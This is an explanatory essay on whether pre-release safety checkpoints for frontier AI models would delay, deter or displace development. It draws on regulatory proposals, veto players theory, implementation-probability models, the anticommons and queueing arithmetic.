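# Does adding safety checkpoints stall AI development or displace it elsewhere?

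## What is a safety checkpoint, and what would count as stalling or displacing AI?

A safety checkpoint is a review that work on a technology must pass before it can continue. Medicines go through checkpoints before doctors can prescribe them, and new aircraft do before they carry passengers. Since about 2023, politicians, researchers and AI companies have proposed similar checkpoints for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. By late 2026, members of both houses of the US Congress were working on bills that would create them.

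Almost every proposal for safety checkpoints raises two fears. One is that review will stall AI because approvals will pile up and useful models will arrive late or not at all. The other is that review will displace AI, moving the work to developers or countries that check less. A project that moves elsewhere hasn't stalled, but one rule can stall some projects and displace others. It therefore makes sense to ask how much of each a given checkpoint causes, and how much it improves safety.

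### From data centre to release

To build a frontier model, a developer, or a cloud company that rents to it, first equips a data centre with specialised chips and secures the electricity to run them. The developer then carries out a training run, in which a program adjusts a vast number of numerical parameters, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Further training follows, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Employees often start working with the model before its release, which is known as internal use. The developer can release the model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets it watch for misuse and withdraw the model later. Or it can publish the weights, which lets anyone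 download and run the model but means that nobody can withdraw it.

A checkpoint could sit at any of these stages. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) raises the possibility of requiring approval as early as the operation of a large data centre. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, describes a related proposal by Egan and Heim for the US government to make cloud companies verify who is buying computing power for advanced AI, much as banks verify customers to stop money laundering. Frontier training uses so much computing power that the company renting out the chips may notice a run that the developer has not reported. But a reviewer at this stage has no model to test.

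*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a gradual way to introduce checkpoints on training runs. Developers would first notify the government of planned frontier runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need permission, as the organisers of rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments already do. Some developers now accept part of this reasoning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would put a checkpoint in the middle of training. The proposed Ban Superintelligence Act goes much further. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that a new federal department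 would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, and that its secretary would decide what counts as advanced.

Carpenter and Ezell point to a difference between models and medicines as a reason to intervene before a model is sold. Thieves can copy the weights of an unreleased model, so development carries its own risk, whereas few people would bother to steal a drug that never reaches the market. Additional training, or new software built around a model, can also change what it can do after testing, and a regulator then has to decide whether the changed model is a new product that needs a new review.

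Internal use raises a separate problem because, as Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, companies often give their own staff versions of models with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models built to comply with any request. These systems may also have permissions that no customer would get, such as the ability to launch training runs. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to publish how they decide whether to use a model internally and whether to deploy it, but would leave those decisions to the developers.

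Most proposals put the checkpoint at release. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats publishing weights and opening API access as separate checkpoints, which is sensible because a developer can withdraw API access but not published weights. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators have discussed letting the federal government block the release of models judged unsafe and letting companies challenge that decision in court. Review can also continue after release. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) includes, for extreme cases, restrictions on models that customers are already using.

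### Four instruments

Calls to "regulate AI" can mean at least four things, and only one of them requires a developer to test a system first and then lets someone else block it from going ahead.

| Instrument | What the developer has to do | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish or report its safety procedures and test results | Only the developer |
| Voluntary testing | Nothing, though it may agree to give outside testers access | Only the developer |
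| Approval regulation | Run required tests before the next step | A regulator, on the strength of the results |
| After-the-fact liability or recall | Pay for harm, or withdraw the model | Nobody beforehand; a court or regulator may act later |

US state laws on frontier models mostly require disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine state bills, codes and voluntary commitments. In its comparison, modest bills built around published safety frameworks had passed in states including California and New York, while the most demanding had failed. Illinois went further and made outside evaluation compulsory. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have also voluntarily agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluate models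 before release.

Fears that checkpoints will stall or displace AI are mainly about approval regulation. Carpenter and Ezell define it as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test before it takes later steps, such as releasing a product, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take some or all of those steps. This definition excludes licences that a firm can get without testing, which are merely barriers to entry, and duties to test and report where the regulator has no power to refuse, which are a form of disclosure. American drug law shows how approval regulation differs from policing products already on sale. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the government inspect drugs on the market and remove them, but Congress did not add review before sale until the 1930s or proof of effectiveness until 1962.

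Testing and veto also affect each other. A firm needs the regulator's consent, so the regulator can insist on how the firm runs its tests. The firm also tests more than it otherwise would, because the regulator probably sets a higher bar than the firm would set for itself. According to Carpenter and Ezell, most of the cost comes from these tests and rather little from the final decision. A deadline for that decision will therefore do little to reduce stalling if the required tests take a year.

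The companies disagree about the veto. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts a proposal from OpenAI, under which the evaluator could not block a deployment, with one from Anthropic, under which the government could block or reverse one. Anthropic's design is still less strict than drug approval, which bars a company from selling a drug until the regulator approves it. In Anthropic's list of options, the agency acts once it has found a violation, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, and it might have to go to court for a remedy. Under this version of the plan, a developer can proceed if it hears nothing from the agency.

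Liability lets a developer release a model but makes it pay if the model causes harm. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes draft House legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. Recall works fairly well for a model behind an API but hardly at all for an open-weight model, because copies remain on other people's computers.

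In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues instead sort proposals into disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, though they caution that such categories are malleable. Real bills mix them. The Senate draft, for example, would combine the power to block with a duty of care, meaning an obligation to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophe.

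### Delay, deterrence, displacement and safer products

A checkpoint can have four results. Delay means that the same work happens later. Deterrence means that developers abandon projects, or never start them, because of the burden they expect from review. People usually mean these two together when they say that regulation stalls a technology. Displacement means that the rule causes activity to move to another country, another actor or an unreviewed stage. The fourth result, which is the checkpoint's purpose, is that the developer finds a fault, fixes it, and releases a safer product than it otherwise would have.

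Some of the four are easier to observe than others. Delay can be measured from dates, but deterrence leaves almost no evidence because nobody keeps a register of models that developers decided not to build. Harms that review prevented are just as hard to count. A tally of the visible effects therefore leaves out some of the drawbacks and some of the benefits.

Displacement can go in three directions, and the first is abroad. Carpenter and Ezell expect that places with cheaper compliance might attract laboratories and computing infrastructure, and they consider common international minimum standards much more important for AI than for medicines. They also show that stricter rules can spread. Europe long regulated drugs less strictly than the United States did, before moving towards the American standard.

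Work may also move to domestic developers that face fewer checks, since any threshold leaves some developers below it. Anthropic's framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. As training methods improve, smaller organisations may be able to build dangerous models without reaching those figures, and Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may become necessary. Open-weight models widen this gap in coverage. *Beyond Training* cites an argument by Gomes that restricting access to them without parallel controls on hardware displaces the risk.

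The third direction is into internal use, which requires no change of owner or location. If review applies only at release, a company can keep using its strongest model internally without releasing it. Kwon and Casper found this gap most clearly in the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would be enforced only once a developer released a system externally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do address internal use, but they leave terms such as "extensively" undefined, and no independent mechanism verifies what companies report. The legal gap is narrower than this may suggest, because *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that in most of the cases it examined, "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Kwon and Casper identify a way companies could avoid review but do not measure how many have used it.

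Researchers often measure displacement as the rise in activity elsewhere divided by the fall where the rule applies. If a rule ends ten projects in one country and four comparable ones start abroad as a result, the displacement rate is 40 per cent. Whether the public is safer also depends on how dangerous the four new projects are compared with the ten that ended.

Whether something happened "as a result" of a rule depends on what would have happened without the rule, which is rarely the same as what happened before it. Suppose a review begins in April and the developer releases its model in June. The review caused two months of delay only if the model would otherwise have come out in April. If the developer would have spent those months on its own safety tests, or waiting for enough chips to serve its customers, the review caused no delay. Likewise, a laboratory that opens abroad after a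 new law counts as displaced only if it would have stayed at home, or never opened, without the law. There would also be some checks without a rule, since the large developers already run their own reviews. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, for example, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

A checkpoint can delay a model's release without slowing AI development. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statements that its staff used the Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development, and that they reported a fourfold average gain in productivity from a preview version. A checkpoint at release would have delayed customers' access without affecting any of this internal use. Kwon and Casper describe internal use as "upstream" of release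 because models that companies keep to themselves help to build the ones they later sell. A checkpoint on training would slow development directly, while a long enough delay at release could slow it indirectly by cutting the revenue that pays for the next training run.

### The case against pre-approval, and the case for it

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro fears that pre-approval would both stall AI development and displace it. Requiring permission, Castro writes, "would introduce delays, uncertainty, and compliance costs that discourage iteration and experimentation." Developers work in cycles of months, whereas safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. Meanwhile, other countries would keep building frontier models, and anyone could download the open-weight ones. Castro also expects politicians to use the approval power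 to delay releases for their own reasons.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the aviation model that Castro rejects. He argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the release of a frontier model that fails high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety." He concedes that regulation can reduce a technology's benefits and discourage innovation, and says Anthropic earlier asked only for transparency because rules written too soon might have missed the real dangers. The discovery that frontier models pose serious cybersecurity risks changed that judgement. He proposes to address displacement through a coalition of democracies that would coordinate safety rules and deny advanced chips to rivals.

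Such a law would bind the company Amodei runs, but it could also benefit that company, since Guha and colleagues warn that some AI regulation could favour powerful incumbents. Castro's aircraft comparison is limited because it uses the length of a review designed for a different product, whereas Anthropic's plan would test only for four kinds of catastrophic risk and would not generally require developers to wait for a permit. Amodei does not estimate in his essay how long that testing would take. Castro would instead give CAISI more money to test models in partnership with developers, who would not have to wait for permission and would make the final decision on release.

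## What does veto players theory predict when another veto is added?

Castro's fear that pre-approval would stall AI rests on a common intuition that less gets done when more people can say no. According to the political scientist George Tsebelis's veto players theory, an extra veto can change nothing or block everything, depending on what its holder wants and what happens if nobody agrees.

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. The status quo is whatever continues if nobody decides anything. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the President are all veto players over ordinary laws, whereas Britain usually has one, the governing party. A veto point is a stage at which someone can block a proposal, so a disciplined party that controls both chambers of a legislature holds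 two veto points but is a single veto player.

The theory's main concept is the winset, the set of alternatives that every veto player prefers to the status quo. If the winset is large, many different changes could pass, and if it is empty, none can. Tsebelis made three claims about the potential for change. It falls as veto players become more numerous, as their positions move apart, and as each becomes more united internally. The last claim is the least obvious. A chamber whose members disagree can assemble different majorities for different proposals, so it sometimes accepts a small change that a single person at its centre would refuse. (If the chamber needs a supermajority, disagreement has the opposite effect, because the extra votes are harder to find.)

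### A scale of strictness

Suppose a legislature is deciding how strictly to regulate frontier AI, on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a ban), and current law stands at 2. Each veto player has an ideal point and prefers whatever lies closer to it. A player at 6 would accept anything between 2 and 10, since 10 is as far from 6 as 2 is. A player at 4 would accept anything between 2 and 6. Both must agree, so the winset (the policies both would accept in place of current law) runs from 2 to 6.

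| Veto players' ideal points | What all of them prefer to the status quo of 2 |
|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | Anything between 2 and 6 |
| 6, 4 and 5 | Anything between 2 and 6 |
| 6, 4 and 3 | Anything between 2 and 4 |
| 6, 4 and 1 | Nothing |

Giving a veto to a player at 5 makes no difference, because that player would accept anything the other two could agree on. Giving one to a player at 3 halves the range of changes that can pass. If the new veto goes to a player at 1, no change can pass, because that player wants looser rules than the current ones and the others want stricter rules.

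Tsebelis calls the case of the player at 5 absorption. A new veto player is absorbed if its ideal point lies in the Pareto set of the existing players, meaning the policies that nobody can change without making at least one of them worse off. On a single scale, this is the stretch between the two outermost players. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, proves that in any number of policy dimensions, an absorbed player never blocks a change that the existing players all prefer. If the existing players all prefer some alternative to the status quo but the newcomer does not, a boundary halfway between the alternative and the status quo, at right angles to the line joining them, separates the existing players from the newcomer. The newcomer therefore can't be in their Pareto set.

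The number of vetoes is therefore a poor guide to how much they block. Ten reviewers with similar views may block no more than the two among them who disagree most, while one reviewer with unusual views could block everything. The theory leaves out the time ten reviewers take and the chance that one refuses by mistake, which must be calculated separately.

The position of the status quo also matters. Players at 6, 4 and 1 can't agree on any move away from 2. But if the law stood at 9, all three would want to loosen it, and each would prefer anything between 3 and 9 to the current law.

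The winset contains every change that could pass. Which one passes depends on the agenda setter, the player who makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal to the others. With players at 6 and 4, an agenda setter at 4 would propose 4 and get it. An agenda setter at 6 would propose something just short of 6, which the player at 4 would barely prefer to current law. An absorbed player at 5 has no influence as a veto holder but would get 5 if it set the agenda. Agenda power matters less as the winset shrinks, and not at all when it is empty.

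In a safety review, the developer usually sets the agenda, because it chooses which model and safeguards to submit. If the theory carries over, the developer will submit the version it likes best among those it expects the reviewer to accept. The reviewer's standard then matters more than the number of officials who apply it. But in the theory's simple model, the alternatives already exist, whereas a safer version of an AI model takes work to build. A demanding reviewer could therefore lead the developer either to build a safer version or to give up, depending on what the improvement costs and what the release is worth.

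### What the veto protects

Tsebelis wrote about policy change, where a veto protects the policy already in force. In a footnote to *Veto Players* (2002), he notes that "winset of the default outcome" would be the more accurate term, although the default is usually the status quo. The distinction is minor in the study of legislatures but crucial for AI, because different proposals have different defaults.

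An extra veto makes the default harder to change, so it can mean less AI or less regulation of AI, depending on what the default is. When a legislature considers its first AI law, the default is no law, and each extra veto makes regulation harder to pass and protects developers' freedom to release what they like. Under approval regulation, a model stays unreleased by default, so each extra signature the developer needs makes release harder. In one version of Anthropic's plan, an agency might have to ask a court to stop a model. The default there is release, so giving the court a veto over stopping the model makes a release safer from interference.

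Governor Gavin Newsom preserved an absence of rules when he vetoed California's Senate Bill 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill would have required developers of large AI models, and the companies that supply their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. The Associated Press, in a report published by Broadband Breakfast as *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures* (2024), described the industry as "rapidly evolving with little oversight". The added requirement of the governor's approval stalled the safety checkpoint without restricting AI development.

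The governor belongs well above 0 on the scale of strictness. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mostly to the bill's targeting. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a "false sense of security", and it applied strict standards even to their most basic functions. So there were at least two dimensions, how strict the rules should be and what they should cover, and a player who wants strict rules may still veto a strict bill because of what it covers. California later adopted SB 53, which relies more on disclosure. That suggests the winset was not empty, though the players' preferences may have changed in the meantime.

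Once a law passes, it becomes the new status quo and the same vetoes protect it. A legislature with many veto players whose preferences are far apart will struggle to create a checkpoint, and later to repair or abolish a bad one. Tsebelis takes no side on whether this stability is good. People who like the status quo will want many vetoes and those who dislike it will want few, which Tsebelis calls a tautology that people ignore surprisingly often.

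Designers can sometimes choose the default that applies when approvers fail to agree. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers AI chips with built-in rules that expire. If new rules need the consent of every approver, any one of them can in effect halt the whole industry. The paper suggests this may be desirable given what is at stake for everyone, but it also describes a fallback in which the chips revert to a stricter baseline when the current rules expire. Governments might then accept new rules without each having a veto, because a government that disliked the rules could revert to the baseline. The paper expresses doubt that major states would accept a baseline that kept them out of frontier research indefinitely. A strict default gives every holdout a lot of power, and states that expect others to use that power against them may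 refuse to join.

A veto also blocks only the route it covers. Tsebelis describes how François Mitterrand, a Socialist President of France, faced a right-wing parliamentary majority that tried to legislate by government ordinance. Ordinances needed the President's signature, and Mitterrand refused to sign. The majority then passed the same measures through Parliament as ordinary laws, which the President could not veto. AI developers have a similar option if a checkpoint covers release but not internal use. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) presents narrow coverage as an advantage, noting that nuclear controls restrict uranium enrichment but not uranium chemistry. This works when the dangerous step is hard to avoid, as enrichment is for a bomb, but a developer can use a model without releasing it.

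### Why agencies and courts gain freedom

When legislators can't agree on changes, agencies and courts have more room to make them. In the earlier example with players at 6, 4 and 1, an agency might reinterpret the law so that policy moves from 2 to 5. The player at 1 would like to reverse this, but the player at 6 would veto the reversal. The legislature cannot overturn any interpretation between 1 and 6, because every move away from it makes at least one player worse off.

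Tsebelis uses this corollary to explain why the US Supreme Court, rather than Congress, took the lead on school desegregation and women's reproductive rights. The European Court of Justice likewise drove European integration while every member government held a veto over new laws, and its role declined after majority voting spread in the late 1980s. The theory's prediction for agencies is less clear. Veto players who distrust each other may write detailed procedures into a law to restrict the agency, but if they also disagree about the procedures, the law may end up vague. If the permit bill Wilkins described became law, a divided Congress might find it very hard to correct the department secretary's definition of "advanced" AI, whether it was too broad or too narrow.

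A country can also set the number of vetoes separately for each policy area. The US, for example, can change interest rates without the agreement of the House, the Senate and the President, because Congress delegated monetary policy to an independent agency. Similarly, a body that reviews AI could in principle decide quickly even in a political system that changes its laws slowly.

### How good is the evidence?

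Some of the evidence for the theory is suggestive. In 1987 the Single European Act introduced majority voting in the Council of Ministers, where by convention each government had held a veto. Hundreds of new laws followed, and the European Union completed its single market within five years. But governments that agree to give up their vetoes probably already want more legislation, so the new voting rule was probably not the only cause.

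*Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2018) is a larger test, covering about 5,600 reform measures in social, labour, economic and tax policy from 13 countries. In coalitions that needed every member party for their majority, governments introduced significantly fewer reforms when the parties at their extremes were further apart. This supports the claim about distance, at least for coalitions in which each party actually holds a veto.

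Steffen Ganghof is more sceptical in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (2003). He accepts that people with a veto will use it to further their interests, but calls this "plain common sense". It is harder to say in advance who the veto players are, what they want, and whether one veto is equivalent to another. Researchers can't observe preferences directly and often infer them from the behaviour they are trying to explain, which risks circular reasoning. In one study of pension reform, the British government made concessions even though it was supposedly a single veto player. The researcher then split the government into several players, and the theory fitted again.

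Ganghof also re-examined Tsebelis's own study of labour laws in Western Europe. The most ideologically diverse government in that study produced on average about one labour law fewer than a single-party government. The result was not statistically significant without four governments, three of which had been in office for a very long time. Ganghof also doubts that the test could have refuted the theory, because it measured parties' positions with rough expert ratings on a left-right scale, and researchers would probably have blamed those ratings for a negative result. Ganghof would rather call the theory "a very coherent theoretical framework" than a testable one. The later study by Angelova and colleagues addresses the reliance on a few governments better than it addresses the difficulty of measuring preferences.

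Ganghof also points out that preferences can change, and that a shock can change everyone's at once. After the United States cut its top tax rates in 1986, left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand cut theirs too, although they did not generally favour lower taxes on the rich. Ganghof attributes this to finance ministers changing their minds about what high rates would achieve. A serious AI incident, or a long run of harmless releases, could likewise change the preferences of veto players who look immovable today.

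Players may also refuse a deal that improves on the status quo. An opposition party, for instance, may not want to help the government look successful. Ganghof measures this with a "sacrifice ratio", the greatest distance a player will accept between a new policy and its ideal point, divided by the distance between the status quo and that ideal point. Tsebelis in effect assumes a ratio of 1. If the player at 4 instead has a ratio of 0.6, and the status quo is 2 points away, it will accept only policies within 1.2 points of its ideal, from 2.8 to 5.2. The winset with the player at 6 shrinks from 2–6 to 2.8–5.2, though nobody has gained a veto or changed their view of AI. A regulator who expects more blame for a bad approval than for a long delay might behave the same way.

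### When the players meet again

The examples so far involve a single decision. Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010) argue in *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* that the prediction can reverse when people expect to make decisions repeatedly. Their model has three groups with different preferences, and either two or all three hold vetoes. In a single round, three vetoes make change less likely than two, as Tsebelis says.

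They then add a second round and let the players in the first round lock their policy in place. If only two groups hold vetoes at a time, each has a one-in-three chance of losing its veto in the next round, so it may lock the policy to protect itself, even though nobody can then adapt the policy to an economic shock. If all three groups hold vetoes in both rounds, none of them fears exclusion or locks the policy, so the system with more vetoes adapts better. Locking is most tempting when the groups want very different policies and expect few shocks. AI developers and their critics do want very different policies, but the technology changes so quickly that locking in detailed rules would harm both.

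Tommasi and colleagues also compared countries and found no sign that those with stable policies were worse at adapting them. Chile's policies, for example, are both more stable and more adaptable than Argentina's. These are correlations, and countries differ in many ways besides their vetoes, but they are hard to reconcile with a simple trade-off between stability and flexibility. Gehlbach and Malesky (2010) use a different model in *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform* and similarly find that extra veto players can encourage reform by weakening special interests that prefer an inefficient version of it, and that they make the reform harder to reverse.

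### Vetocracy

Outside political science, the popular version of the argument is "vetocracy", or rule by veto. Francis Fukuyama, who coined the word, applied it to the United States in *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (The American Interest, 2013). He contrasts the US budget, which goes through months of committees and deals, with the British one, which Parliament usually approves in a single vote within a week or two. In another example, the port of Oakland began planning in the 1970s to dredge its harbour for larger ships. Several federal agencies and their state counterparts had to approve the plan, and opponents challenged successive versions in court. The final plan emerged only in 1994, at many times the original cost estimate.

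In an interview quoted in the American Enterprise Institute's *How the Vetocracy Paralyzes Progress*, Fukuyama says the American system worked tolerably for most of the 20th century because the two parties overlapped, so he does not blame the number of vetoes alone. This fits Tsebelis's claim about distance, since the constitution kept the same veto players while their positions moved apart.

The evidence for vetocracy is weaker than the word's popularity suggests. City Journal's *Is American Government in Decay*, a review of Fukuyama's work, objects that his work oversimplifies the political stalemates it relies on. In Astral Codex Ten's *Ezra Klein On Vetocracy*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks why regulation keeps growing if the government can't do anything. He tentatively answers that the government can still restrict action, including its own, even when it struggles to build.

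Part of the puzzle comes from using one word for two defaults. The budget is a decision about policy, while the Oakland plan was a project that needed permission. A country can have plenty of regulation and little construction because vetoes in Congress make old rules hard to repeal and vetoes over projects make new harbours hard to dredge. This does not explain how new rules keep getting past the vetoes in Congress. Oakland is also a single case, so we can't tell from it how long an ordinary project waits, or how much of the wait comes from the number of approvals rather than the lawsuits.

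## Does the chance of finishing collapse as approvals multiply?

The best-known argument that approvals can stop a project almost nobody opposes also comes from Oakland. In the mid-1960s the Economic Development Administration (EDA), a new federal agency, picked the city for a job-creation programme. The plan was for the agency to fund a hangar and a terminal, and for a company to lease the terminal, expand, and hire minority workers (O'Toole, *The EDA in Oakland*, 2011). The money was available, local officials seemed to be in favour, and there was little open conflict. The EDA committed more than $20 million within months to a city with a highly competent manager and detailed plans, according to a review from the time (Wicker, *Implementation*, 1973). After several years, almost nothing had happened on the ground.

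The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky investigated why in their book *Implementation* (1973), which drew on hundreds of interviews. They blamed causes "of a prosaic and everyday character", because the project needed many approvals from many participants, who then had to stick to what they had agreed.

Pressman and Wildavsky multiply the chances of success at each clearance. If a project needs 70 clearances, each succeeds with probability p, and no result affects any other, the chance that all of them succeed is p^70. That is 49 per cent if each clearance has a 99 per cent chance, 2.8 per cent if each has a 95 per cent chance, and about one in six million if each has an 80 per cent chance. At 80 per cent each, just four clearances bring the total below half. *Can Implementation Work?* (Hayes 2001) quotes their conclusion: "The cards in this world are stacked against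 things happening".

Proposals for AI involve far fewer clearances than this. A model that needed permission for its data centre, its training run, its internal use and its release would face four checkpoints. If it had a 95 per cent chance of passing each one, it would have an 81 per cent chance of passing all four, although each checkpoint could require several signatures.

### Asking again

In 1982 Elinor Bowen replied that the calculation leaves out most of what people do when they want a project to succeed. For example, they can ask again after a refusal. If each attempt has an 80 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, a clearance that allows three attempts fails only if all three fail, which happens 0.8 per cent of the time. The project's chance of passing all 70 clearances is then 0.992^70, or about 57 per cent, compared with one in six million when every refusal is final.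 Allowing a fourth attempt at each clearance would raise it to 89 per cent.

Bowen also suggested shrinking the proposal and bundling clearances so that participants settle several at once. If 70 clearances become seven packages, each with an 80 per cent chance of approval, the project has a 21 per cent chance even without retries. This assumes that a package is no harder to approve than a single item, which may be optimistic. Another tactic is to get early agreements that make later ones more likely.

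The bandwagon conflicts with the original calculation's most important assumption, that reviewers decide independently. Suppose ten reviewers each approve 80 per cent of projects. If their decisions are independent, only 11 per cent of projects get through. If they all rely on the same evidence and always reach the same verdict, 80 per cent get through, and the last nine reviewers make no difference, like Tsebelis's absorbed veto players. Reviewers' demands can also conflict. If one agency wants to keep a model's weights secret and another wants outside testers to have full access to them, satisfying the first makes it harder to satisfy the second, and the project's chance of approval may be lower than the independent calculation suggests.

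Bowen's retries also rely on independence, in this case between attempts. A second attempt helps if the first failed because of a missing document or an overworked official, but much less if the reviewer has a settled objection. Suppose one reviewer in a hundred would refuse the project however often the applicant asked. Then a project with 70 reviewers has at most a 49 per cent chance, even with unlimited retries. Developers can sometimes remove a settled objection by changing the model, but then the review has changed what they do, which is often its purpose.

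The chance of finishing collapses if refusals are final and unrelated, but falls much less otherwise. It's hard to say which case is typical. Alexander (1989) tested the calculation in *Improbable Implementation* and concluded that its result depends on its assumptions, that the probabilities have no empirical basis, and that the model fits only one special case of how programmes get carried out. O'Toole similarly describes the theory as an explanation fitted to the Oakland story afterwards. There was also some disagreement about whether the Oakland programme had failed. Wicker mentions a 1968 book by the EDA's own Oakland representative that presented the programme as a major success, although the city still had not solved its unemployment problem.

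### When every reviewer can charge for consent

Approvals can also reduce activity without anyone refusing. The legal scholar Michael Heller noticed that many buildings in 1990s Moscow stood empty while kiosks crowded the streets outside. Anyone who wanted to use a building needed permission from several parties, any of which could refuse. Heller called this the tragedy of the anticommons. A resource goes to waste because too many people can exclude others from it, whereas in the tragedy of the commons a resource is overused because too many people can use it.

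*Symmetric Tragedies* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2000) models this formally, using a hypothetical car park where drivers need two permits, each sold by a different person. The sellers set their prices independently.

Suppose that when the permits cost P in total, the share of potential users who still want to park is 1 − P. If the other sellers charge R between them, a seller who charges p earns p(1 − p − R), which is highest when p is (1 − R)/2. When all n sellers do this, each charges 1/(n + 1). The total price is then n/(n + 1), so use falls to 1/(n + 1) of what it would be if parking were free. Use falls to a half with one seller, a third with two, and a tenth with nine.

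The sellers' combined income also falls, from 0.25 with one seller to 0.09 with nine, because each ignores the sales the others lose when it raises its price. If the two permit sellers merged, they would cut the total price from two-thirds to a half, let more cars in, and earn more. A single office can therefore help even if it demands everything the separate offices did, as long as it considers the combined burden.

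Buchanan and Yoon's model is an imperfect fit for safety review. They apply it to building permits and to a proposed resort in Sardinia that needed the consent of the tourist board, a hotel agency and a wildlife agency. But they acknowledge that officials may not want to maximise fees and may be allowed to refuse only with cause. An AI reviewer is more likely to ask for another test than for money. The model still partly applies, because the reviewer gains reassurance from the test while the developer pays for it, and no reviewer has much reason to notice that the combined list of tests has become too long. Merging the offices may help less here because, as Buchanan and Yoon point out, a "genuine zealot" may not care about any compensation on offer.

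The formula also counts every lost use as waste. Buchanan and Yoon say that environmental authorities have prevented some harmful development as well as some that was beneficial. Low use is a good outcome if the unused resource is a model that would help people make biological weapons.

How much activity is lost also depends on how badly the applicant needs each permit. In the model in *Fragmentation in Property*, underuse grows with the number of fragments and with how much more valuable they are together than apart. Approvals are an extreme case, since a developer with four of its five required approvals can't release anything. These losses, like deterrence, are hard to see. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, in *The Wealth of the Commons*, gives the example of drug research blocked by dozens of patent owners, and notes that innovators don't publicize the cures they abandon.

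### In sequence or in parallel

A project that eventually gets every approval may still finish late. The delay depends a lot on whether the reviews happen one after another or at the same time. Five 30-day reviews take 150 days in sequence and 30 days in parallel.

Some reviews take longer than others, and parallel reviews finish only when the slowest one does. Suppose each review is equally likely to take 20 days or 60. Five in sequence take 200 days on average. Five in parallel take about 59, because at least one is very likely to take 60. A sixth review adds an average of 40 days in sequence but less than one day in parallel. The number of reviews is therefore a poor predictor of delay unless one also knows which reviews run in sequence and which run in parallel.

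Sequential review does save work, because after an early refusal the remaining reviewers don't have to assess the project. With five reviewers who each approve 80 per cent of projects, sequential review takes about 3.4 reviews per project on average, while parallel review always takes five. It may make sense to start with a test that takes little work and that many projects fail, then run the rest in parallel. Parallel review also works badly if one reviewer's demands affect the other reviews. Retraining a model to pass a cybersecurity test could change how it performs on a biology test, and the biology reviewer might then have to start again.

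### Waiting for a reviewer

Much of the time that an application spends at an agency may be spent in a pile. The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer who takes applications in order. Applications arrive at random, and the time each one takes also varies at random. If the reviewer can handle c applications a month on average and a arrive, the average time from submission to decision is 1/(c − a) months. For a reviewer who can handle ten a month, and counting 30 days to a month, this gives:

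| Applications per month | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days |
| 8 | 15 days |
| 9 | 30 days |
| 9.5 | 60 days |
| 9.9 | 300 days |

In every row, the work takes three days on average and the rest of the time is spent waiting. A reviewer with spare time can clear a backlog soon after a busy week, but one who is nearly always busy takes months to catch up, because more applications arrive in the meantime. If ten or more arrive each month, the backlog keeps growing and the average wait never levels off.

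When an agency is near full capacity, small changes in review time or capacity have large effects on delays. With nine applications a month, a new requirement that makes each review 5 per cent longer nearly doubles the time to a decision, from 30 days to 57. Raising capacity from 10 to 11 applications a month cuts the 300 days in the last row to 27. This is one reason to let applicants pay for more reviewers, as drug companies do at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It can also lead people to blame demanding rules for delays that arise because the agency is slightly too small.

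Retries raise a project's chance of finishing, as in Bowen's calculation, but they also lengthen the queue for every other project. Suppose 7.5 new projects arrive each month at the reviewer who can handle ten. If every application succeeds, the average project waits 12 days for approval. If one application in five fails and developers resubmit until they pass, the reviewer receives almost 9.4 applications a month, and the average wait for approval rises to 60 days.

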